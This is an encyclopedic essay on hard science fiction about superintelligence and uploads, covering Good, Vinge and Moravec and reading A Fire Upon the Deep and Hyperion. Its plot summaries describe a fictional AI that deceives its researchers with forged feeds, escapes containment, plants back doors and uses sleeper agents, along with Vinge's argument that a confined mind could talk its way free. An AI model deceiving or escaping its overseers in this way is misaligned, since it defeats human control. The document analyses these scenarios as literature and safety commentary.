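# Hard science fiction of superintelligence, self-improvement and uploads

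## What hard science fiction, the singularity and uploading mean

Hard science fiction is fiction whose inventions are meant to be consistent with known science, or at least with rules the author has stated. Between Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), some novelists in or near this tradition wrote about superintelligence, uploads and posthumans. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Uploads are minds that run as software after a machine has scanned the brain. Posthumans are beings descended from humans or made by them, whose limits and motives are no longer recognisably human.

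Most of the underlying ideas are older than the novels. The statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument about self-improving machines in 1965, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a mind might leave its brain in 1988, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the two ideas together under the name "singularity" in 1993. Three mostly online communities took up both the essays and the fiction. The Extropians, a transhumanist movement that hoped to extend human life and ability through technology, started their mailing list around 1990. SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, began around 2000, and LessWrong, a forum on rationality, opened in 2009.

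### Why readers check a novel

The earliest use cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *hard science fiction* is from November 1957, when the reviewer P. Schuyler Miller wrote of "'hard' science fiction" in the magazine *Astounding*. The entry's definition requires that a story not violate known scientific laws, a standard few well-known books would meet. The SF Encyclopedia's *Hard SF* entry suggests that a rigorous definition may not be possible, since stories with faster-than-light travel are regularly called hard SF. It uses a looser standard, respect for the scientific spirit, which means that whatever happens should have a natural explanation.

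The habit of checking the science goes back at least to a 1953 article by Hal Clement about the planet he had designed for his novel *Mission of Gravity*. *The Closely Reasoned Technological Story* (Westfahl, 1993) recounts that Clement described the checking as a game in which readers try to find as many statements as they can that conflict with current science, and the author tries to leave them as few as possible. Readers of Larry Niven's *Ringworld*, a novel about an artificial ring that encircles a star, pointed out that the ring could not hold its position, and Niven had to add stabilising rockets in the sequel. The complaint makes sense only because an author of this kind states premises and implies that the events follow from them. A reader who accepts the premises can refute that implication by showing that the events do not follow.

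Clement knew that writers can avoid errors by choosing subjects on which science has little data, but he had little interest in building stories that way. Superintelligence is such a subject. It has no equations, so a fictional mind is harder to check than an orbit. Readers can still check how much computing the mind needs, how long a signal takes to cross it, where its energy comes from, and whether it follows the author's rules throughout the story. The SF Encyclopedia also warns that the genre's assumption that problems have solutions can lead authors to construct thought experiments they already know how to solve. A novel can therefore show that a scenario is internally consistent, but it is weak evidence that the scenario is likely.

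### Good's intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an intelligent system makes itself better at making itself better. The classic argument for it fills one short passage by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
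2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. People therefore need to invent only the first such machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

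Once the definition is granted, the first three steps are hard to reject, but the argument is weaker at the fourth. A machine's ability to design its successor doesn't determine how much better the successor will be or how long the work will take. If each round brought half the gain of the previous one, improvement would continue forever, but the total gain would never reach twice the first. Good gave no rate of improvement, and later writers tried to supply one with growth models of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

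Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did not intend the paper as a warning, and the condition that the machine be docile appears in a subordinate clause. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but felt he was in no position to guess the principles of later ones, which machines would design.

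### Vinge's singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had been publishing science fiction since 1965. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up, together with its users, as a single entity. The interface between person and computer might become so close that the user would count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one from nothing, though he was not confident that it was any safer.

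All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware. Citing Moravec, Vinge extrapolated from the steady growth of computing power and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had already been predicting AI within thirty years for three decades, so he added dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, as the LessWrong post *Deep Dive* (2023) observed, but as of late 2026, the 2030 limit is still four years away. Vinge also quoted Good, who thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

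Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals, and they would create even more intelligent minds at shorter intervals. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's mid-1990s interview with him for *Wired*, Vinge said he had chosen the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

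People often use Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's "singularity" for the same thing. In the Singularity Institute paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "singularity" as a later name for the intelligence explosion. But either could happen without the other. An explosion might run into physical limits that people could calculate beforehand, and the future might become unpredictable without any machine redesigning itself.

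Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He was equally doubtful that a superhuman mind could be kept confined. If you were confined to your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, one week of their time would be about nineteen thousand years of yours. That would be long enough to think of helpful advice that would also set you free.

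Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for this kind of mind, which is human in kind and merely fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, would arrive at a single human insight. The distinction matters for the novels because a writer can do a good deal with weak superhumanity but very little with the strong kind.

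Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assumed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, hardware improvement would level off, and machines would be impressive but never become conscious.

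### Uploading

The best-known procedure for uploading comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Retellings such as ibiblio's *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describe billions of minute fingers peeling away brain cells. The procedure is usually summarized as "neuron-by-neuron replacement", but Moravec's own versions use larger pieces. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) describes replacing clumps of about 100 neurons. In *Mind Children* and *After Life* (1989), an article Moravec adapted from the book, the surgeon works layer by layer.

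In one imagined form of uploading, the patient is awake, with the skull numbed, while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of brain structure to write a program that behaves like the top layer, then adjusts it until its output nearly matches that of the living tissue. The patient is given a button that, while pressed, makes electrodes replace the tissue's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. If pressing and releasing the button makes no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant tissue and moves down a fraction of a millimetre to the next layer. This continues until the skull is empty. The old body then dies, and the program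 wakes up in a new one.

An upload can do things that no brain can. Moravec gave it a speed control that lets it think a thousand times faster, so it would experience a month as most of a century. It can travel as a laser signal, store a copy of itself in case of accidents, and run as several versions at once and merge their memories afterwards. In Vinge's terms, an upload at high speed is weakly superhuman from its first day and becomes something more only when it starts to rewrite itself. Moravec thought the rewriting would begin with boredom, which a mind running a thousand times faster would have to turn down.

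Moravec based his hardware estimate on the retina. A million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying about ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. That makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise multiplier, which gave ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. The multiplier is the weak point, because using it means assuming that the rest of the brain does roughly the same sort of work as the retina.

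Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, separates the question of whether an upload would be the same person from the question of whether a computer can host a mind at all. Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process going on in a body, so whatever preserves the process preserves the person. He contrasted this with the view that a person is the matter of a particular body, in which case uploading kills the patient and leaves an impostor. He accepted that, on his own view, two copies are one person at the moment of copying and then gradually diverge, so erasing one immediately destroys nothing, but killing one after a year is murder. Several of the novels build their plots on this consequence.

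The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, attacked Moravec's assumption that the mind is computation. He distinguished three views. In the first, thinking, including awareness, is computation, and uploading could work as Moravec said. In the second, held by the philosopher John Searle, a computer could imitate a brain's behaviour without any awareness, so an upload would act like the patient but experience nothing. In the third, which Penrose believed, the brain does something that no computer can imitate, so an upload would not even behave correctly. Penrose added that a patient losing the brain bit by bit might become less and less able to notice the loss, so awareness could fade away while each test seemed to go well. This objection weakens the button test, because a program that reproduces a layer's signals exactly will also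 produce the same report that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. The test can therefore show that the copy is accurate, but not whether Moravec or Searle is right.

Penrose also complained that Moravec had not marked where the science ended and the science fiction began. He did not object to the speculation as fiction, and thought that in that form it could suggest possibilities scientists had missed.

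### The mind an author cannot write

For the novelists, superintelligence was also a problem of craft. Vinge had published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain, in 1966. When he proposed a story about a human being with amplified intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down; in the wording given by *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a note on a personal website, Campbell told him that neither of them could write it and nor could anybody else. (The same note suggests that Campbell may simply have meant that he would not buy it.)

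It is hard to write the decisions of a far more intelligent character, because an author who could work out what such a mind would do in a given situation would already be that intelligent. A novelist can imitate a faster mind by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, but extra time does not help in imitating a qualitatively better mind, just as it would not give a dog human insight. By 1993 Vinge thought that hard science fiction writers in general had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their own careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

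Vinge first tried to get past the wall in the 1980s. His novella *True Names* (1981) grew out of an evening when a stranger started a conversation with him on a university computer. Vinge told Kelly that he got out of it by claiming to be a personality simulator. The hackers in the novella meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal names from the government and from each other. Salon (1999) found that much of the story already read like reportage, apart from the marauding artificial intelligences and the uploading. The superhuman mind in the story starts out as that of an ordinary old woman who is losing her faculties. She writes programs to replace them, until she seems extraordinarily quick online, and she hopes to finish replacing them before her body dies. Moravec considered this a particularly slow and gentle form of mind transfer. It also suited a novelist, because the character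 who becomes more intelligent than the reader has human reasons for doing so.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does the opposite and leaves the superior minds out. Its characters travel to the far future inside stasis fields, in which no time passes, and find an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind "like an abandoned playground", as the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry puts it. They have to solve a murder, a problem that human minds can handle. They missed the singularity and can only argue about what it was.

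Later novelists found a few other ways around the difficulty of portraying minds greater than our own. In *Blindsight*, Peter Watts mainly shows what the stronger minds do, through a human narrator who struggles to interpret it. In *Permutation City*, Greg Egan makes computing scarce, so his uploads think more slowly than biological humans. Elsewhere Egan argues that a mind may be faster than ours or hold more in memory, but that once a mind can reason about anything at all, no other mind exceeds it in kind. Of all these approaches, only this last one contradicts Vinge, because it amounts to saying that strong superhumanity does not exist. The others accept the limit on what a writer can portray and work within it.

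Vinge's own next answer was to have physics forbid such minds. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy, and where Earth lies they allow only limited artificial intelligence. This makes room for human characters but makes the book less useful as a forecast, since no known physics works that way and Vinge did not believe the real Earth had any such protection. *A Finite Future* (2011), a Tor.com essay, calls the singularity "completely kooky" but credits Vinge's belief in it with producing one of the best settings in the genre, much as a strict verse form can produce a good line.

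## A Fire Upon the Deep: a hostile superintelligence released from an archive

*A Fire Upon the Deep* came out a year before Vinge's essay on the singularity and shared the 1993 Hugo Award with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. In the novel, human researchers follow instructions they find in an abandoned archive and revive an ancient superintelligence, the Blight. One ship escapes, carrying a possible weapon against the Blight and a hold full of children in cold sleep. It lands on a medieval planet whose inhabitants, the Tines, look like dogs. For much of the book, a small rescue party races the Blight's fleet to that planet.

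### The Zones of Thought

The novel's galaxy has four regions, called the Zones of Thought, and the laws of nature set a different limit on intelligence in each. The Zones roughly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass, so thought is hardest near the crowded centre and easiest in the empty space outside.

| Zone | Where it lies | What works there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Not even human intelligence |
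| Slow Zone | Farther out, including Earth | Human minds, simple computers, ships slower than light |
| Beyond | Stars about four-fifths of the way out, and regions well off the galactic disc | Faster-than-light travel, antigravity, AI of roughly human level |
| Transcend | Mostly more than 40,000 light-years from the centre | Superintelligences, known as Powers |

Accounts differ on how intelligent AIs can be in the Beyond. *A Finite Future* puts them at human level, while the SF Encyclopedia says they can be superhuman. The novel suggests a gradual change across the region. Links between minds and computers work badly in the Middle Beyond, but travellers from the High Beyond keep wearing theirs there, and the human archivist Ravna Bergsndot considers some of these travellers close to superhuman.

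The limits apply to brains as well as machines, as the history of Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, shows. He once joined a fleet of twenty ships in search of advanced civilisations. Its captain reasoned that the oldest races would live near the galactic core, where stars are close together and black holes could supply power, but this was exactly the wrong direction. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships began to drop out of contact, some through computer failure and others through gross incompetence. Pham remembers the last survivors "staggering around at about IQ 60" and suspects that they killed themselves by fiddling with the life support. Vrinimi Organization, which runs a communications hub in the Beyond, later revived him.

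Ravna compares the Beyond to a deep ocean. The Powers live at the surface, where they fish and sometimes poison the upper waters, but they can't effectively reach the bottom. Useful things also drift down. Only a nearly sentient factory can make antigravity fabric, for example, but the fabric keeps working for a while lower down. On Ravna's home world, a year of an academic's income might buy a square metre that wears out within the year.

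Ravna thinks that without the Zones, human-level intelligence would probably not exist. The Beyond's communication network is billions of years old, and races have been turning into Powers throughout that time. If physics were the same everywhere, one unfriendly Power could have taken over the whole galaxy before humans evolved. The Zones therefore explain why beings like humans still exist, and they let human decisions have some effect on the outcome. An introduction published by Macmillan (2020) describes the result as "a describable universe within which stories can be told".

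*Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge* (Letson, 2011) describes the Powers as entities that might as well be gods. Vinge mostly keeps them offstage, but he still had to portray superintelligence now and then. One Power, Old One, acts through Pham. After the Blight kills Old One, fragments of its plans, which Vinge calls godshatter, remain in Pham's head. They take over his brain for hours at a time, and a few hours may yield one instant of thought at a Power's level, which he can't remember afterwards. This lets a human character carry out a superhuman plan that neither he nor Vinge needs to understand. The exception is the prologue, which Vinge (1992) wrote partly from the Blight's own point of view, although he said in a manuscript note that he really didn't want to. The narrator there offers human emotions only as rough translations of what the Blight feels.

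As hard science fiction, the Zones are a rule that Vinge invented and tried to obey. In his notes, he worried that many stars would drift between Zones as the galaxy turns, which should give races in the Slow Zone evidence that the other Zones exist. He reduced the problem by assuming a symmetrical galaxy without a central bar. The Milky Way does have a bar, so a reader playing Hal Clement's game of spotting errors could count this as one.

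### How the Blight gets out

The researchers come from Straumli Realm, a human colony in the High Beyond. They find the archive beneath the ruins of a small planet just inside the Transcend. It has been cut off from the network for about five billion years. They name their settlement the High Lab, bring their families, and expect to stay one to five years, which should be long enough to work out where the archive came from and learn a secret or two that would make the Realm rich.

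They have what would now be called a safety case. They reason that a library isn't alive and runs no programs, and they plan to read this one with their own clean computers. They also plan to put off linking it to the outside, mainly because some existing Power might seize their find.

The danger comes from following the archive's recipes. The first recipes describe a local network faster than anything the researchers have at home. They build it and add nodes, and further recipes modify the nodes. After about a year, the network has become superhuman almost without the researchers noticing. Its processes are far too complex for the computers they brought, which now serve only as front ends to machinery that nobody at the lab understands.

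By then no supply ship has come to the lab for six months, a precaution the archive itself had suggested early on. The Blight can now show the researchers false pictures on every camera and forge every message from home, and no visitor will arrive to contradict it.

Two of the researchers, Sjana and Arne, are suspicious. They confer in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching, although even the dust at their feet is probably monitoring them. Uploaded copies of the pair, left over from the lab's first experiments with "ego-level programs", are also loose in the network. The copies realize that a mind as capable as the Blight should already have found and erased them. Since it hasn't, they conclude that the archive must have held something besides the Blight, perhaps an antidote.

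The Blight is three days old at this point. Vinge conveys its growth by writing that each hour is longer for the Blight than its whole past, and that shortly before the end each second is as long. Taken literally, this means that its accumulated experience at least doubles every hour, then every second. This is faster than exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, because the Blight's doubling time shrinks by a factor of 3,600. A quantity that grows like this would become infinite at a definite moment if nothing stopped it.

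For days the humans have been putting their children into cold sleep on a freighter and refitting an armed frigate. The Blight knows and is mildly amused. Just after both ships take off, it checks the lab's oldest database and finds that somebody loaded a container of quantum data onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight rushes the rest of its growth and, in ten seconds, changes more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years, but its only weapon is a communications laser.

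The frigate's crew have shut down most of their sensors, because any signal they receive could carry an attack. One sensor has to stay on because it reports faults in the stardrive, and the ship can't jump without it. The laser reaches this sensor and, through it, a back door that the Blight had earlier planted in the ship's code. The Blight takes control milliseconds before the jump, but the drive has already committed to it, and the frigate explodes. Two hundred thousand kilometres away, the freighter jumps to safety, and the Blight scarcely notices. The database entry was apparently a decoy, since the freighter carried the antidote. When the Blight searches its own code, it finds blind spots that somebody other than the humans had built into it from the start.

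### Why caution was not enough

Pham later asks how the researchers could have failed so badly. They had put their lab far from anywhere, they seemed to be repeating an experiment that others had done before, and they could have stopped as soon as anything differed from the records.

The trader Blueshell replies that this sort of caution is enough lower in the Beyond. It fails in the Transcend because a recipe for superhuman machinery can be properly examined only there, and a recipe that runs on hardware of its own design becomes sentient. A safe test would have to take place where the recipe can't work, so it would show very little, however careful the testers were.

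Ravna guesses at the rest from a hundred similar disasters. In her account, the early machines outperform anything in the Beyond and seem well behaved. Then something leaks into the lab's network and begins to alter the information there. False evidence makes the most cautious staff look incompetent. Invented threats lead to demands for emergency action, which brings more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. She is wrong in one respect, because some of the researchers did see what was happening and organised an escape. But the prologue supports her main point, that people who get all their information from a system can't use that information to check the system.

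In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls that Straum was originally an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He dropped that version because the plot was weak. The published version applies more widely, since its disaster requires only clever researchers who hope to get rich and trust the archive enough to bring their children.

### Officials, networks and Skroderiders

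Straum falls soon afterwards, although it is more than a hundred light-years from the lab. Blueshell was there and noticed that certain officers of the Crypto Authority had begun to act as if someone else were controlling them. They were useful targets because whoever controls a civilisation's codes can decide which messages it trusts.

The fullest account of the Blight's later conduct is a message called *The Blight’s goal at the Bottom*, which an intelligence agency in the High Beyond posts to the network. The Blight's automatic agents have tried to break into nearly every node at the top of the Beyond. It has physically stolen several archives and murdered at least three Powers while searching for something. The Blight's stability alarms the agency most. Other hostile Powers have been almost as strong, but the agency considers this one less than a Power in that it shows no sign of developing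 further, and so may never lose interest in the Beyond.

The Blight's oldest weapon is the Skroderiders, a species of plantlike beings that includes Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk. By themselves, Riders can hardly move or form short-term memories, so each rides a skrode, a six-wheeled cart that lets it do both. The skrode's design is more than a billion years old, and the Riders are among the few races that have stayed stable for so long. They trade everywhere, and everyone likes them.

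When the rescue ship stops for repairs at a space habitat called Harmonious Repose, Greenstalk wanders off with some local Riders in the middle of a deal. Soon afterwards she helps them ambush Pham, chatting in her normal friendly voice until a mine goes off. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Pham theorizes from this that an earlier Blight designed both the Riders and their skrodes billions of years ago as its tools. The fan wiki TV Tropes interprets the species' long stability as part of the same plan, since a race that died out or transcended would have been no use as a sleeper agent.

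The timing supports the theory. According to the agency's message, the Blight stopped its search about two thousand seconds before the rescue ship left Harmonious Repose, and a fleet began to assemble within six hours. The Blight seems to have learned the ship's destination from Greenstalk. During the pursuit, its fleet sends thirty messages in the format that Riders use for skrode maintenance. Pham orders the ship to reject them unread, then worries about whether it did, because Riders also designed the ship and he can't tell how many back doors there are besides the one he has found.

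### Judgement under rumour

These messages travel over the Known Net, which the SF Encyclopedia compares to the computer networks of the 1980s and early 1990s. It works much like Usenet, the discussion system of that period. Messages go to interest groups with names like War Trackers, and each has a header listing the languages it has been machine-translated through. Nobody can visit the scene of the events described, since it may be thousands of light-years away and controlled by the Blight.

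One popular theory, according to SuperSummary, is that the Blight spreads through humans. The Alliance for the Defense promotes this theory and calls for attacks on human colonies. The theory has some basis, since humans woke the Blight and Straum was a human realm. The Alliance then bombards Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home, and announces that it has destroyed a third of the Blight's potential for expansion. Survivors report in a distress call that at least twenty-five billion people are dead. The attack does nothing to the Blight, whose carriers are the Skroderiders.

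The intelligence agency reasons much better. It receives its news by several routes that share no relay, so no single relay could have tampered with all of it, and it admits that this doesn't rule out errors or lies at the source. It says where its speculation begins. Then it asks why, if the Blight can seize the top of the Beyond for good, this has never happened before. It concludes, correctly, that the Blight probably did appear before and that something stopped it.

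People also disregard good information. At a beach party, Blueshell hears from a humble, forgetful Rider that the researchers had planned an escape. When he passes this on at Relay, the Net's busiest hub, hardly anyone takes him seriously. Relay is overloaded at the time with enquiries about Straum.

After the ambush, Pham wants to tell the Net what the Riders are. Ravna refuses because she expects the news to set off a massacre of billions of innocent Riders. She has just lost her family to a similar theory that was false, and she sees that a true one would have the same effect. But her silence leaves every other civilisation exposed to agents it trusts. Vinge does not reverse her choice or show that it was right.

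### The Tines

A single Tine is not very intelligent, but a pack of roughly three to eight thinks together as one person. Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), an interview with Vinge, explains that the members share thoughts by ultrasound. The SF Encyclopedia describes the packs as more gestalt than hive mind, because each pack is a separate individual and doesn't merge with others into a common will.

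Two packs that come too close drown out each other's thoughts, so even allies keep their distance and look uneasy when they meet. One pack can read with three of its members while two others stare at a starship. A pack can survive the death of a member and take in a new one. The queen, Woodcarver, includes ailing old members and two puppies. Sudden losses are much worse, and after two members of the warlord Steel die, Woodcarver's soldiers find the rest of him wandering and whimpering.

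A pack is one person because of the speed and volume of communication among its members, and the same idea appears in the prologue. The two uploads in the lab's network are separate people only because the link between them carries little more than human speech does. On a better link they would merge into something larger. Moravec had imagined uploads that merge their memories at will. Vinge made the boundary of a person depend on bandwidth and then gave the Tines radio, which he said in the interview he expected to complicate their lives considerably. He also drafted and cut a passage near the end in which packs briefly join into superpacks.

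Steel gets his technology from Ravna through Jefri, a boy from the refugee ship who corresponds with her over a slow radio link. Steel controls Jefri, who thinks Steel is his protector. Through him, Steel asks how to make guns to defend himself against raiders, who are in fact Woodcarver's people, the better side in the war. Ravna is far more advanced than Steel, but he can still deceive her because everything she knows about his planet comes from him. The researchers at the High Lab were in the same position as Ravna.

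### The Countermeasure

The refugee ship carries something called the Countermeasure. By analogy with network security, the intelligence agency guesses that an ancient civilisation or Power defeated an earlier Blight, destroyed every copy of its recipe that it could find, and distributed a defence to archives everywhere in case it had missed one. The defence stayed inactive in any archive where no Blight was running, so the Straumers activated it when they started the Blight.

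On the Tines' world the Countermeasure looks like mould on the walls of the ship's hold. It isn't conscious, since no conscious being that powerful could exist there. Somebody in the Transcend, or above it, built it to work low in the Beyond, but it can only disturb the boundaries between Zones at random until Pham's godshatter guides it.

At first the Countermeasure increases the danger. It draws power from the local sun, which goes dark, and pulls the boundary of the Slow Zone inwards, so that the planet lies for a few minutes in something like the High Beyond. The Blight's fleet, almost two days away, speeds up until it is minutes from arrival. The new conditions also allow the Countermeasure to call for help, and something very distant answers. The boundary then surges outwards and catches the fleet thirty light-years short of the planet, where no ship can exceed the speed of light. Survivors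 from Sjandra Kei, on Pham's advice, had already destroyed the ships that were fastest below light speed, so the rest will take about a thousand years to arrive.

Few novels about machine intelligence show stopping it doing so much harm. Pham, who dies using the Countermeasure, thinks its wave may travel one thousand or ten thousand light-years and perhaps reach into the Transcend to bury the Blight. Everybody in its path loses faster-than-light travel and advanced machinery at once. Ravna thinks of the trillions of people living in peace there and calls the Countermeasure a saviour that will kill a million civilisations. None of these people had a say, and hardly any will learn why it happened.

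The ending depends on a power that readers had little reason to expect. Vinge knew this, and in his notes he imagines a suspicious reader who has already seen the author pull one "rabbit out of the hat" and fears he will also bring Pham back to life.

### What later safety arguments share with the Blight

The failure of containment remains the most credible part of the story. Several premises of Blueshell's argument apply to real AI research, including that developers can't fully examine a capable system without running it and that a system may behave well until it no longer needs to.

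The Blight also seeks power, as later writers expected a superintelligence with almost any goal to do. It takes over networks, archives and fleets, and it removes rivals that could stop it. It thinks of the fleeing humans as microbes and lets their freighter go because a few survivors don't matter, a mistake that eventually leads to its defeat. Later writers assumed only this kind of indifference when they argued that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The Blight fits their arguments less closely because it also preys on lesser minds. Ravna knows this is rare, since nearly all Powers see such minds as cockroaches and have better things to do than exterminate them.

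The largest difference is that the High Lab researchers assembled the Blight from an archive instead of designing it. Its aims and methods of deception were already in place, so readers can learn little from the novel about how a developer might give a new mind good aims, or find out which aims it has acquired. The Blight's growth is also weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, because it is recovering abilities it had five billion years earlier, whereas Good's argument concerned machines that must design each successor for the first time.

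The refugees survive because the Blight weakens as it follows them down toward the Slow Zone. Real physics has no such zone, so a hostile system on Earth could pursue people anywhere without weakening. The refugees also have help from Old One and from whoever built the Countermeasure. One reader who had just reread Vinge's novels noted this help in a 2026 LessWrong essay and saw little reason to expect such luck in our world.

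### Focus and language models

The same essay argues that Vinge described life with large language models decades before they existed. Its main example is *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a prequel set about 30,000 years earlier and entirely within the Slow Zone. The characters never learn that the Zones exist, but the reader knows, which is why Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) calls the book a tragedy.

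Since strong AI is impossible there, a society called the Emergents uses people instead. They infect experts with a controlled dose of the mindrot virus. Those who survive become Focused: they can work without distraction but lose most ordinary human concerns. The Focused translate, program and analyse data for their owners, who often treat them as slaves and can't always reverse the condition. The essay compares their output with that of language models and finds similar faults, including hallucinations and reward hacking, in which a worker satisfies the measure of success without doing the task.

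The essay draws another parallel with *The Children of the Sky* (2011), in which the rescued children have grown up on the Tines' world. They were used to computers that turned a rough request into a working program. The Slow Zone limits the ship's computer to roughly what real machines could do in 2022, and the children regard writing algorithms by hand as work for infants. Some of them rebel, largely because they want their old tools back whatever the danger.

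A commenter objected that Vinge's AIs, as they remembered them, acted much more like agents than like language models. The essay's author replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance lies mostly in the Slow Zone, while the Powers remain inscrutable. The author thus concedes much of the objection, since the Blight pursues fixed aims across the galaxy and nothing in the novel suggests that it learned from human writing. Language models are closer to Focus, but that comparison also counts against one of Vinge's premises. The Emergents infect and enslave experts because they believe that no machine in the Slow Zone could match the flexibility of a human mind at such work, yet real language models now translate and program.

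## Hyperion: the TechnoCore and its dependence on human brains

Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos consists of four novels. *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) tell how the Hegemony of Man, an interstellar society, comes to an end. *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) take place nearly three centuries later. In the first two books, seven pilgrims travel to the planet Hyperion to petition the Shrike, a metal creature that moves through time and impales its victims on a tree of thorns. Their story also involves the TechnoCore, a society of AIs that peacefully left human control more than three hundred years earlier. Unlike Vinge's Blight, which attacks within days of waking, the Core has been humanity's ally and main supplier for centuries.

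### What the Core supplies

The Hegemony covers more than two hundred planets, most of them in the WorldWeb, where people travel instantly from one planet to another through portals called farcasters. The Core builds and runs the farcasters, and humans don't understand how they work. The Core also looks after the planets' computer networks. The AI Advisory Council, which SuperSummary describes as part of the Core, advises the government.

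Rich people live in houses whose rooms are on different planets. The poet Martin Silenus, one of the pilgrims, once owned a house with thirty-eight rooms on thirty-six worlds, including a bathroom on a raft in the open sea. *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words* (Otero i Besolí, 2024) describes a more ordinary dependence. Citizens carry a device called a comlog, which gives them information and proves who they are, and a pilgrim whose comlog can't connect compares the experience to being blind and deaf. All this information has not made people more knowledgeable, and they have mostly lost the ability to memorise, do research or read from a page.

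Palmer (1999), in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, compares them to rich people living on their parents' money. They can choose among many pleasures but have no political choices. Palmer takes this as an exaggerated picture of wealthy countries in the late twentieth century, and on that reading the Cantos are at least as much about consumers as about AI.

### Three factions and the Ultimate Intelligence

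The reader learns about the Core's politics from Johnny, who hires the detective Brawne Lamia to find out who murdered him. Johnny is a cybrid, an AI persona in a human body. The Core modelled him on the poet John Keats, using Keats's poems and biographical records. He isn't an upload, since nobody scanned Keats's brain before he died in 1821. The murder destroyed only Johnny's body and several days of his memory, and the culprits also belong to the Core.

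Johnny describes three main factions. The Stables, who include some of the oldest AIs, believe that the Core and humanity need each other. The Volatiles were behind the secession. They now consider humans useless and dangerous and want to exterminate them. The Ultimates care only about building an Ultimate Intelligence, whatever that does to people.

The Ultimate Intelligence would be able to predict everything. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* says the Core can already predict 98.9995 percent of human events up to two hundred years ahead and wants to predict the rest. It pursues this partly by reconstructing the past, which is why it rebuilds dead poets and appears to have made a full-sized copy of Earth. Lamia concludes that the AIs are trying to build God. The planet Hyperion is an obstacle because it contains the Time Tombs, structures travelling backwards from the future. The Core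 could not work out what is inside them even if it knew everything about the present.

The missing one percent probably makes the rest of the Core's predictions unreliable too. In the Locus interview *Dan Simmons* (1997), Simmons quoted a soil expert's remark that ecology is more complicated than we can ever think, and called this the essence of chaos mathematics. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless.

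Simmons then makes the project theological. In EBSCO's summary, a future machine god faces a human god with three parts: Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds, a kind of quantum reality. Empathy has fled into the past to avoid the conflict, and the AIs have used the nightmares of billions of people to create the Shrike, whose cruelty is meant to lure Empathy out. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 17.5*, traces the framework to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who thought consciousness was evolving towards a final unity.

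### The secret of the farcasters

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, fleets attack the WorldWeb. They seem to belong to the Ousters, humans who have adapted their bodies to life in space. But Ouster leaders tell one of the pilgrims that the fleets aren't theirs, and that only the Core could have launched such an attack. An admiral then sends the government a recording of an autopsy on a supposed Ouster, whose body destroys itself as a cybrid's would.

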